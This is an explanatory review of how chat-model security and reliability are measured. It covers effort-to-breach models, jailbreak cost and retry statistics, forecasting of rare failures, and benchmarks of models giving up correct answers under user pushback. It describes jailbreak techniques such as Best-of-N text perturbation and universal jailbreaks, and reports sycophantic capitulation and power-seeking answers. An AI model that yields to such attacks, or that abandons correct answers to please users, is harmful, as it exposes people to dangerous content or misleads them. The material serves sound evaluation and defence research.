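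### Littlewood's analogy: effort in place of time

A security test result means little unless we know how much effort went into the attack. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to make that effort part of the definition of security. Security ratings at the time, such as those in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", graded the safeguards that developers had put into a system, but a better grade did not guarantee fewer breaches in use. Reliability engineers could already estimate how often a system would fail in operation, and Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar measure for security. They matched reliability concepts to security concepts as follows.

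| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Failure | Breach: behaviour that departs from the security requirements |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Usage environment | The population of attackers and what they do, together with normal use |
| Time to next failure | Attacker's effort to next breach |

Their requirements include whatever people would reasonably expect, even if nobody wrote it down, so people may decide that an event was a breach only after it happens. This approach suits a chat model because its specification is never complete.

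The last row of the table is the important one. Ordinary faults can make a system fail whenever it is running, so it makes sense to count failures per hour. But a system that nobody attacks can run for years without an intentional breach, and those years are not evidence that it would resist an attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore measure how much effort attackers spend. Effort can include money, hours, skill and preparation, such as practising on a different system beforehand. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

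R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. The chance of a breach by that point is F(e) = 1 − R(e). The hazard, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, is the rate at which breaches arrive per unit of effort when none has happened yet.

Suppose the hazard is constant and the mean effort to breach is seven hours. Then the probability that the system withstands e hours of attack is R(e) = exp(−e/7), so an attacker succeeds 13 per cent of the time with one hour to spend and 68 per cent of the time with eight. To estimate breaches per year, the owner would also need to know how many hours attackers will spend. Littlewood and colleagues keep those hours separate because they depend mainly on who is attacking.

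#### The difficulties they admit

Reliability theory usually assumes a stable operational profile, meaning a fixed distribution of inputs. Attackers violate this assumption because they abandon approaches that fail and invent new ones that neither they nor the owner had imagined. A constant hazard is also doubtful. The hazard falls if attackers try their best ideas first and then run out of good ones, but it rises if they learn from their failures. Littlewood and colleagues think the two tendencies might cancel out, and say that only experiments could settle the question.

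They also question whether the effort of separate attackers can be added together. Under the simplest assumptions, a hundred attackers who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one who spends a hundred hours. That seems unlikely if the hundred all try the same few ideas. R(e) also might not fall to zero as effort grows, since some systems might withstand any amount of it. After one successful breach, others may follow with almost no further effort.

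Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and said they were far from being able to assign numbers to particular systems. They suggested controlled experiments in which "tame" attackers would try to break into a designated system while researchers recorded the attackers' effort.

#### How well the analogy fits a chat model

Such experiments are much easier with a chat model because attempts are messages, which companies charge for by length, and a program can send thousands of them, starting a new conversation each time. FAR.AI's test is close to what Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, but it uses an automated attacker instead of a tame human one.

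One of their assumptions, that nobody repeats a failed attack, is sensible when a system responds to the same input in the same way, but it fails for chat models. A chat model draws its replies at random, so an attacker whose message fails once may succeed by sending it again.

The problem of later breaches taking little effort is also worse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes universal jailbreaks as recipes for consistently extracting harmful information. Once someone posts such a recipe online, the next attacker needs hardly any effort, so the distribution of E describes only the first discoverer. However, the company that hosts the model can block the recipe for all its users at once, and attackers must then start searching again.

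A breach of a chat model can also be partial. Littlewood and colleagues point out that each failed password guess leaves fewer possibilities, so an attacker's reward can grow before any breach occurs. Similarly, an attacker might get a third of the harmful instructions from each of three refused or half-refused requests. A grader that marks every reply as a success or a failure would record three failed attacks.

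Littlewood and colleagues would treat a refund paid to an honestly mistaken customer as an accidental breach, and measure such breaches over time with ordinary reliability methods. They note that a single model can cover both accidental and intentional breaches only if one knows how attackers' effort is spread over time. Few operators know this, which is a good practical reason to report a separate figure for each kind of breach.

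### Measuring effort in dollars, computation and hours

#### FAR.AI's cost per jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort mainly in money. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, and got about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are averages over a search that continued after its first success. The total for Grok was about $3,700.

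Another estimate covers an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak, since a real attacker may need only one. The cost is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of combinations tried before one works, times the number of attempts per combination. The simulated attacker tests each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The calculation also discounts near-duplicates, because variants of the same trick are not separate weaknesses.

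| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Where the search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues calculated with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least about $14,200 to find one, if one exists. This lower bound is the same for Grok in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it does not show which model is better defended.

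The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. Without the eight-request screen, the cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok rises from $102 to $719. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest domain. That figure is apparently the simple average, because the estimate that discounts near-duplicates is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. The ranking of the models is much more stable. Under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini was second, and the other two cost more.

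The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical results do not support this, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The average cost of finding a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain was $58.

FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that fails can be broken with techniques that other companies already block, but passing doesn't rule out that it may be open to attacks nobody ran. The prices are also based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

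#### Counting computation

Money is a natural unit when a company sells access, but prices change. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the arithmetic operations that an attack requires. They object to the usual practice of reporting the success rate after a fixed number of queries, because that rate is 100 per cent whether a model fails on the first query or the tenth. It also counts all queries equally, although one kind of attack can need many times more computation per query than another.

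They ran three kinds of attack, with up to ten queries per goal, and plotted the share of goals breached against the average computation used. This "risk-compute curve" is close to an empirical version of Littlewood's F(e), with computation as the effort. They summarize the curve by the computation needed to breach half the goals.

One study tested two versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, on 200 harmful behaviours from a standard benchmark. The versions had 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For a computation-heavy attack that needs access to the model's internals, the computation required to succeed on half the behaviours was 20 times greater for the larger model, rising from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations. For a lighter attack that reuses stock wording, it was only 2.8 times greater, rising from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion.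 An attacker who can choose will use the lighter attack, so the smaller increase is the relevant one.

Even these increases overstate how much harder the larger model was to attack successfully. It has about 15 times as many parameters as the small one, so each query takes more computation whether or not the attack succeeds. The success rate after ten queries better separates resistance to attack from computation per query. Between the small model and the larger one, it fell from 99 to 73 per cent for the attack that uses more computation and from 99 to 94 per cent for the one that uses less.

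Averages can hide weak spots here as well. In a Qwen model with additional safety training, the computation needed for the low-compute attack varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and the safeguards against cybercrime were much easier to breach than those against harassment. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open models, relied on a fallible automatic judge, and did not try attacks that adapt to a particular defence. Their results are therefore better evidence for the method than for the strength of commercial systems.

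#### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. These specialists adapt their attacks, so their times cover the kind of search that FAR.AI left out. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first for biological misuse requests took ten minutes of expert time, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

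The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. It counted a jailbreak only if the answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The time required varied widely between companies. Within the same model, jailbreaks were often much easier to find for harmful requests outside biology than for biological ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

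The fortyfold difference between ten minutes and seven hours is less precise than it sounds, because each time seems to come from a single search. If breaches arrive at a constant rate, one search that took seven hours is compatible with a mean of about 2 to 280 hours. Two searches of equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in twenty. There is stronger evidence that the second system was better defended in the kinds of attack used, since the first system was breached through a public weakness and the second through a new attack. To estimate the whole distribution that Littlewood and colleagues wanted, the institute would need many experts to attack the same system independently while its developer left every weakness unfixed.

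## From a failure rate to an attacker's chance of success

Littlewood and colleagues wanted to know how likely a system is to withstand a given amount of effort by an attacker. The simplest way to put more effort into attacking a chat model is to try again. If the tries are independent and the model fails each one with the same probability p, then p, which reliability testers already measure, is enough to calculate the attacker's chance of succeeding within a given number of tries.

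The chance that the model gets through n uses without a failure is

R(n) = (1 − p)^n

This is the model's reliability over n uses, and the same formula as pass^k. An attacker needs only one failure, so the chance of success in n tries is

S(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 per cent, a customer who asks one question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a bad reply. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one, and an attacker who tries 5,000 times is almost certain to. Half of attackers who keep trying succeed within 693 tries.

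A customer who asks 1,000 questions has the same 63 per cent chance as the attacker of getting at least one bad reply, but most of the customer's other replies are useful. The attacker discards the refusals and uses only the failure.

An operator can convert the number of tries into a length of time. If the airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and one in a thousand is an attempt to get harmful instructions, it faces ten tries a day. With p at 0.1 per cent, a breach becomes more likely than not after about ten weeks.

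### What a clean test cannot exclude

Suppose a tester runs n prompts and sees no failures. The true p might be zero, or it might be too small to show up. To find an upper limit, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than about 0.1 per cent.

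That result is good for an operator thinking about ordinary customers, but much weaker for security. An attacker who also has n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the upper limit, (1 − p)^n is 0.05 by definition, so the attacker succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Even after a clean test of 3,000 prompts, an attacker with 3,000 similar tries could therefore have a 95 per cent chance of breaking the model. This is the worst case that fits the test, not an estimate of what will happen.

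After m clean tests, the worst-case chance that an attacker succeeds within N tries is 1 − 0.05^(N/m). With 3,000 clean tests, that chance is 3 per cent for an attacker with 30 tries and 26 per cent for one with 300. To bring it down to 5 per cent for an attacker with 3,000 tries, the tester would need about 175,000 clean tests, or 58 for each of the attacker's tries. Few testers can run that many, which is one reason to search for failures instead of relying on sampling to find them.

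### Two models with the same failure rate

So far every prompt has had the same p. Now suppose that model A has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each prompt, while model B always fails on 1 per cent of prompts and never fails on the rest. A test that runs each prompt once gives both models an average failure rate of 1 per cent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, sent once | 1% | 1% |
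| One random prompt, sent 100 times: at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| 100 random prompts, each sent once: at least one failure | 63% | 63% |
| A prompt that has already worked, sent again | 1% | 100% |

Retrying helps an attacker against A but not against B, which gives the same result each time a prompt is repeated. A and B are the two extremes. For any other spread of failure rates that averages 1 per cent, an attacker who tries a random prompt 100 times has a chance of between 1 and 63 per cent of succeeding at least once.

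An attacker who changes the prompt each time does equally well against both models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that only the average success rate matters if every try is an independent attack on a randomly chosen request.

After the first success, B is easier to exploit than A. Getting 100 harmful replies from A takes about 10,000 tries. With B, an attacker needs about 100 tries to find a weak prompt, which then works every time, both for that attacker and for anyone who reads about it online. Consistency limits what attackers gain from retrying a prompt, but it lets them reuse any weakness they find.

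A repeatable failure also helps the defender. An engineer who receives a report of a working prompt for B can reproduce the failure, fix it and check the fix. For A, the same report identifies a prompt that works one time in a hundred, and blocking it leaves all the others unaffected. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency metric is nearly the same for both systems, at 0.96 for A and 1 for B.

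### How success grows with the number of tries

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, making small random changes to the text of each request until the model gave a harmful reply or the tries ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, gave a harmful reply to 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The share rose to 41 per cent with 100 altered versions of each request, and to 78 per cent with 10,000. The models are now obsolete, so the percentages are out of date, but the way the share grew with the number of tries is still informative.

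Some requests must be far harder to break than others. If all requests were equally hard and 100 tries broke 41 per cent of them, each try would succeed about 0.5 per cent of the time, and 1,000 tries should break more than 99 per cent. But 22 per cent of requests survived 10,000 tries.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(S) = a × N^(−b)

where S is the share of requests broken within N tries, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. The two Sonnet figures imply a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries nearly halves −log(S). By fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries, the researchers forecast the share broken after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

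#### Retrying the same wording

Much of this growth came from changing the text. Against GPT-4o, trying 500 altered versions of each request succeeded for 56 per cent of requests, 22 times as many as repeating the original wording 500 times. So the model was fairly consistent on any one wording but much less so across wordings.

Hughes and colleagues also sent each prompt that had worked another 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the share of repeats that worked ranged from 15 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker who had found a working prompt could therefore expect it to work again within a few tries, whereas on model B it would work every time.

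At a temperature of zero, successful prompts tended to work either nearly every time or almost never, so lowering the temperature moved the models towards B. This gave limited protection against the original attack, reducing the final share of broken text requests by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, because the altered wording supplied enough variation on its own.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

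Running 10,000 tries on every request is expensive, so several teams have tried to predict the result from fewer.

#### From 100 tries to 1,000

Trying each request 100 times and putting its observed success rate into the repeated-try formula gives wrong answers for the hardest requests. If a request fails all 100 times, its estimated success rate is zero, so the formula gives it no chance of succeeding in any number of tries. But a request with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of failing all 100 tries and a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

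Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the success rates are spread across all the requests. They assume that the spread follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If each request has its own fixed rate and the tries are independent, the share of requests still unbroken falls approximately as N^(−α), where α is one of the distribution's two parameters. A small α means that many requests have rates close to zero, so additional tries break few of them. Having tried each request n times, a tester can then predict the result for a larger number N:

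1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

If 40 per cent of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 13 per cent survive 1,000. If all requests had the same rate, only about 0.01 per cent would survive 1,000 tries.

The team tested the method on the same 159 requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two automatic graders. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For example, random text changes broke 92.6 per cent of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 tries. The new method predicted 89.4 per cent and the obvious one 77.2 per cent.

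Which attack is most successful can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack generated by a specially trained model was more successful than random text changes on the first try. By the fifteenth try, the random changes were more successful, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on about 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained attack. A tester who chooses an attack by its success on a single try may therefore choose the wrong one for estimating what a persistent attacker could do.

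The Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually break. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a share π of requests never breaks, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. With 100 tries per request, though, a tester can hardly tell an unbreakable request from one that breaks once in a million tries. The difference matters to an attacker with ten million tries, who would almost certainly break the second request, but hardly to one with 1,000.

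#### Whether the exponent is constant

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli tried each of 400 harmful requests up to 10,000 times on two small open Qwen models. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, so a forecast with a constant exponent would overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after many tries.

Biroli's alternative to the Beta method assumes that fewer requests have success rates extremely close to zero. It forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta method was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other. Each fit used 100 variations of a request, but Biroli collected 300 replies to each variation, so the better forecast used 30,000 replies per request. Most of the attacks added random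 noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a customer of a hosted service could not do.

The size of the test set also limits how far the curve can be extended. Once the attacker has broken nearly all 400 requests, the rest of the curve describes only the hardest one. Earlier researchers reported that success starts to grow faster at this stage, but Biroli argues that the apparent change comes from running out of requests. A tester with 40 requests would reach that stage sooner and should be more cautious about extending the curve.

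Discarding requests on which every attack failed is also a mistake. When Biroli left out requests with too few successes to fit individually, the typical success rate per try for a Llama model appeared to be about 13 per cent instead of 6, which made the model look more vulnerable than it was.

#### From a test to a deployment

An operator's problem is slightly different. Deployed models receive far more queries than any test contains, and most queries arrive once, each with its own probability of a bad reply. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is

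1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is the repeated-try formula with unequal rates. The difficulty is that the most dangerous queries are rare. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a type of query that turns up once in 100,000, and that query might contribute most of the risk.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest queries in a large deployment will be. They first estimate each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if the query has never produced it. They then take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that the extreme end of the distribution should form a straight line, and extend the line. For instance, they can use the growth in risk from the top 1 per cent of queries to the top 0.1 per cent to predict the risk of the top 0.001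 per cent.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small samples with results from much larger ones. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all settings, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

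Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something nobody has yet seen, but it leaves an attacker's chance of success very uncertain. If the forecast for a query is 1 per cent, the true probability might be 0.1 or 10 per cent. With 100 tries at that query, an attacker would have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and would almost certainly succeed in the second.

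The same method works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The questions were artificial, but an operator with many customers has the same reason to care about rare failures whether or not anyone is trying to cause them.

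### What breaks the formulas

#### Attackers who adapt

All these forecasts assume that later tries resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A real attacker reads the refusals and changes approach, which increases the chance that each try succeeds (p), not just the number of tries (n).

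Adapting an attack can raise its success rate much more than repeating it does. No curve fitted to the results of the fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran would have predicted how easily their adapted attacks got through the same defences. For the same reason, a rule-of-three limit calculated from ordinary customer prompts does not apply to prompts found by deliberate search.

#### Tries that are not independent

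Sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that repeated samples count as separate attempts only if something varies, either in the prompt or in the model and its defences. It recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. The ratio is useful for detecting duplicates, but a high value does not prove that the attempts are independent, because a model can word the same refusal in many ways.

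Correlation between results also weakens the evidence from a test that finds no failures. Suppose the 3,000 prompts in the earlier example are 300 situations, each written in ten ways, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The tester then has only 300 independent results, so the upper limit on p is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

#### Rate limits and bans

The formulas put no limit on the number of tries, but a hosted service can. If p is 0.1 per cent and the service allows 50 tries a day, an attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of success each day and needs two weeks to reach a 50 per cent chance overall.

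Account bans have a stronger effect. Suppose that each failed try also carries a 1 per cent risk of a permanent ban. A try is then about ten times as likely to end in a ban as in success, and the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.01)

or about 9 per cent, however patient the attacker is. With ten accounts the chance rises to about 61 per cent, so the effort to breach now depends mainly on how easily the attacker can open new accounts. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that, since real attackers have limited budgets, making attacks expensive can protect a model as well as lowering their success rate does. A test that runs without the operator's limits and bans will therefore overstate what an ordinary attacker can do to the deployed system, though it remains a fair test of the model.

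#### Graders that make mistakes

The chance that a grader makes at least one error grows with the number of tries, just as the model's chance of failing does. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, then after 100 tries it will have recorded at least one successful attack for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never fails. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand for this reason. But their searches stopped at replies that the automatic grader had wrongly flagged, which made the success rate of attacks on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off.

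Missed failures have the opposite effect and raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If the grader misses a share m of real failures, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(n × (1 − m)). With the 23.6 per cent miss rate of FAR.AI's grader, the limit after 3,000 clean tests would rise from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent. This correction is modest, provided that the grader misses failures at random and not in one particular category.

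False alarms can be far worse. Biroli ran two automatic graders on the same replies, and the first flagged 4.4 per cent as unsafe while the second flagged 0.3 per cent. In a blind human audit of replies from one of the Qwen models, only 14 per cent of the replies flagged by the first grader were harmful, compared with 79 per cent of those flagged by the second. Biroli's forecasting method worked about equally well with either set of labels, so a curve can fit the data closely even when most of the flagged replies are harmless.

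## Giving up a correct answer under social pressure

A customer who booked five hours ago asks the airline's assistant whether she can still get a refund, and it correctly says she can. She replies that she is fairly sure the window has closed. The assistant apologizes and agrees with her, and she loses her money. A jailbreak test would miss this failure because it checks for forbidden content, and she did not ask for any. A standard accuracy benchmark would also miss it because it scores only the first answer, which was right.

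### How a pushback test works

The tester asks a question with a known answer and records the reply. A scripted user then objects without offering any new evidence, for example by expressing doubt, claiming to be an expert, saying that most people disagree, or repeating the objection. The tester records whether the answer changes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) defines two rates for such a test:

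- flip rate = the share of initially correct answers that are wrong after pushback
- recovery rate = the share of initially wrong answers that are correct after pushback

("Recovery" can also mean returning to the right answer after a flip. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, propose a consistency score that takes account of such returns and of stability in the early rounds.)

If the user objects several times, the tester can also record the turn of first flip, the round in which the model first gives way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes SYCON-Bench, a benchmark that counts rounds this way. A flip rate means little without the number of rounds, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of flipping in each round would lose about a third of its correct answers over eight rounds if the rounds were independent.

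Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. After pushback, it abandons a fifth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones.

| | Right after pushback | Wrong after pushback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Wrong at first | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

With initial accuracy A, flip rate f and recovery rate r,

final accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)r = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

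The 13-point fall in accuracy is the net result of 18 changes for the worse and 5 for the better. Another model could also finish at 77 per cent by abandoning 13 right answers and correcting no wrong ones. A model that never changed its answer would score better than both, with a flip rate of zero and a final accuracy of 90 per cent, but if a customer pointed out one of its ten mistakes, it would repeat the mistake.

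Pushback leaves accuracy unchanged when A × f = (1 − A) × r, where A is the model's accuracy before pushback, f is the share of right answers it gives up (the flip rate) and r is the share of wrong answers it corrects (the recovery rate). At 90 per cent accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so pushback helps only if the flip rate is less than a ninth of the recovery rate. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* gave up 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 12.5 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy on any set of questions of which the model initially gets more than about a quarter right.

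*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends checking a break-even condition before calling pushback harmful, and reporting self-corrections alongside flips away from correct answers. It also finds that when replies are too short for a model to finish its reasoning, flipping and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer. With enough room, the two behave differently, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

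### The wording of the objection

A model's answers vary between runs, so some would have changed without any objection. To correct for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and subtracted the share of answers that changed without it from the share that changed with it. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers to long arithmetic problems when asked again with no objection.

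One study found that some models give way more often to a stated opposing opinion, and others to a challenge that only disputes the answer. On 240 short moral dilemmas, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than after no objection, while a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the challenge 21.7. Across ten models, the ranking under opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under challenges (−0.01). A tester who only asks "are you sure?" may therefore pick a model that gives way easily when customers state opposing opinions.

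The effects were also about 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly than on those where it always gave the same answer. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these figures measure how easily a model's verdict changes, not how often it makes a mistake.

A model's skill at a task only partly predicts how well it stands by a correct answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student doubts a correct solution to a problem in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed the solution 76 per cent of the time, although it solved only 64.5 per cent of the problems itself. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution 98.5 per cent of the time and solved 95 per cent of the problems. A model that approved every solution would score 100 per cent on this part, so these results should be read alongside the benchmark's test of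 error detection.

### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a separate passage before they answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, investigated whether this reasoning also goes wrong when a model gives up a correct answer under social pressure. They tested three openly available models, mainly Qwen3-32B, on 700 four-option general-knowledge questions, 700 harder questions from MMLU-Pro (most with ten options), and 700 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

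After the first answer, the simulated user raised eight objections in random order. The user expressed doubt in two ways, complained of feeling misled, claimed that most people disagreed, called the reply stupid, claimed to be an expert, and twice proposed a specific wrong answer. None of the objections contained evidence. Qwen3-32B also graded the reasoning. It read only the reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and recorded which answer it reached. The table gives Qwen3-32B's results.

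| Questions | Separate reasoning | Flip rate over eight rounds | Share of first flips where the reasoning was still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| Arithmetic | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

One question was about where in the throat and mouth tonsil tissue is found. After the user expressed doubt once, the model went through the options again in its reasoning and settled on C, the correct answer, but its reply gave D.

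On general knowledge, turning the reasoning on made the model much harder to talk out of a right answer. Flips in which the reasoning also failed fell from about 156 to 33, while flips with correct reasoning rose from about 23 to 34. The share of flips with correct reasoning therefore rose from 12.8 to 50.7 per cent mostly because the other kind became rarer. Li and colleagues conclude that separate reasoning creates this gap between reasoning and answer, but the counts suggest a milder interpretation.

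Qwen3-32B was therefore grading its own reasoning, but the mismatch does not seem to be a grading error. GPT-4o, used as an independent grader, read the reasoning in 100 of these cases and found the same answer in 86, no clear answer in 13, and a different answer in one. Immediately after the reasoning, the model also gave the correct letter the highest probability in 84 per cent of the cases examined, but its complete reply gave another letter. This happened mostly when the user had proposed a particular wrong answer, and Li and colleagues suggest that the user's letter influences the model late in writing its reply.

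One attempted repair was to generate a new answer to match the reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On general knowledge questions, this did harm in 56 per cent of the cases where it intervened and corrected the answer in 13 per cent. The new answer was often the user's wrong option, because reasoning written under pressure discusses that option too. The mismatch may be more useful as a warning. An airline with access to the reasoning could pass conversations that contain a mismatch to its staff.

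There is little evidence from other models. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons in a separate passage, and its reasoning was still correct in 9 of its 17 flips on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers made to reason inside its ordinary reply, reasoned correctly in 2 of its 9 flips.

### Philosophical pressure

A user can also argue that the model has no business holding a position at all. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, introduce PPT-Bench, a set of 90 questions that apply four kinds of philosophical pressure:

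- Epistemic destabilization: nobody can be certain of anything, so the model should not insist on its answer.
- Value nullification: there are no objective values, so the model's reasons carry no weight.
- Authority inversion: the model's reasoning has no more authority than any other.
- Identity dissolution: no lasting self stands behind the model's replies, so its earlier statements do not bind it.

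The questions concern facts, ethics, safety, social norms and the model's description of itself. Each is asked on its own, with the philosophical argument in the same message, and in a four-turn conversation where the user adds a second argument. GPT-4o compared the replies under pressure with the replies to the question alone and counted both partial and full retreats as capitulation.

With a single message, capitulation rates ranged from 23.3 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super 120B to 86.7 per cent for Ministral 8B. Most of these capitulations were partial, and no model fully reversed itself on more than 12.2 per cent of questions. Au and Noronha acknowledge that their score mixes changes of position with hedging. On a sample of 30 replies, two human graders agreed only 70 per cent of the time about whether the model had given way at all.

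Au and Noronha describe the failure patterns of the four types as statistically separable, but the single-message results support this for only one model, DeepSeek V3.1, which gave way on 77.3 per cent of the authority questions and 30 to 39 per cent of the others. If the types made no difference, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of a result this strong in at least one of the eight model configurations they tested. Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B also showed significant differences in the four-turn conversations, but that test counted three wordings of each question separately, which exaggerates the evidence if a model responds to the wordings alike.

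The change in ranking between one message and four turns is more striking.

| Model | Capitulation, single message | Capitulation, four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 66.0% | 20.8% |

The model that best resisted a single message ranked third of four in the longer conversation. The longer version may be easier for some models because they state their position before the argument against it appears. Huang and Zhang found that a model is more likely to repeat an answer that is already in the conversation, though that would not explain why Nemotron got worse.

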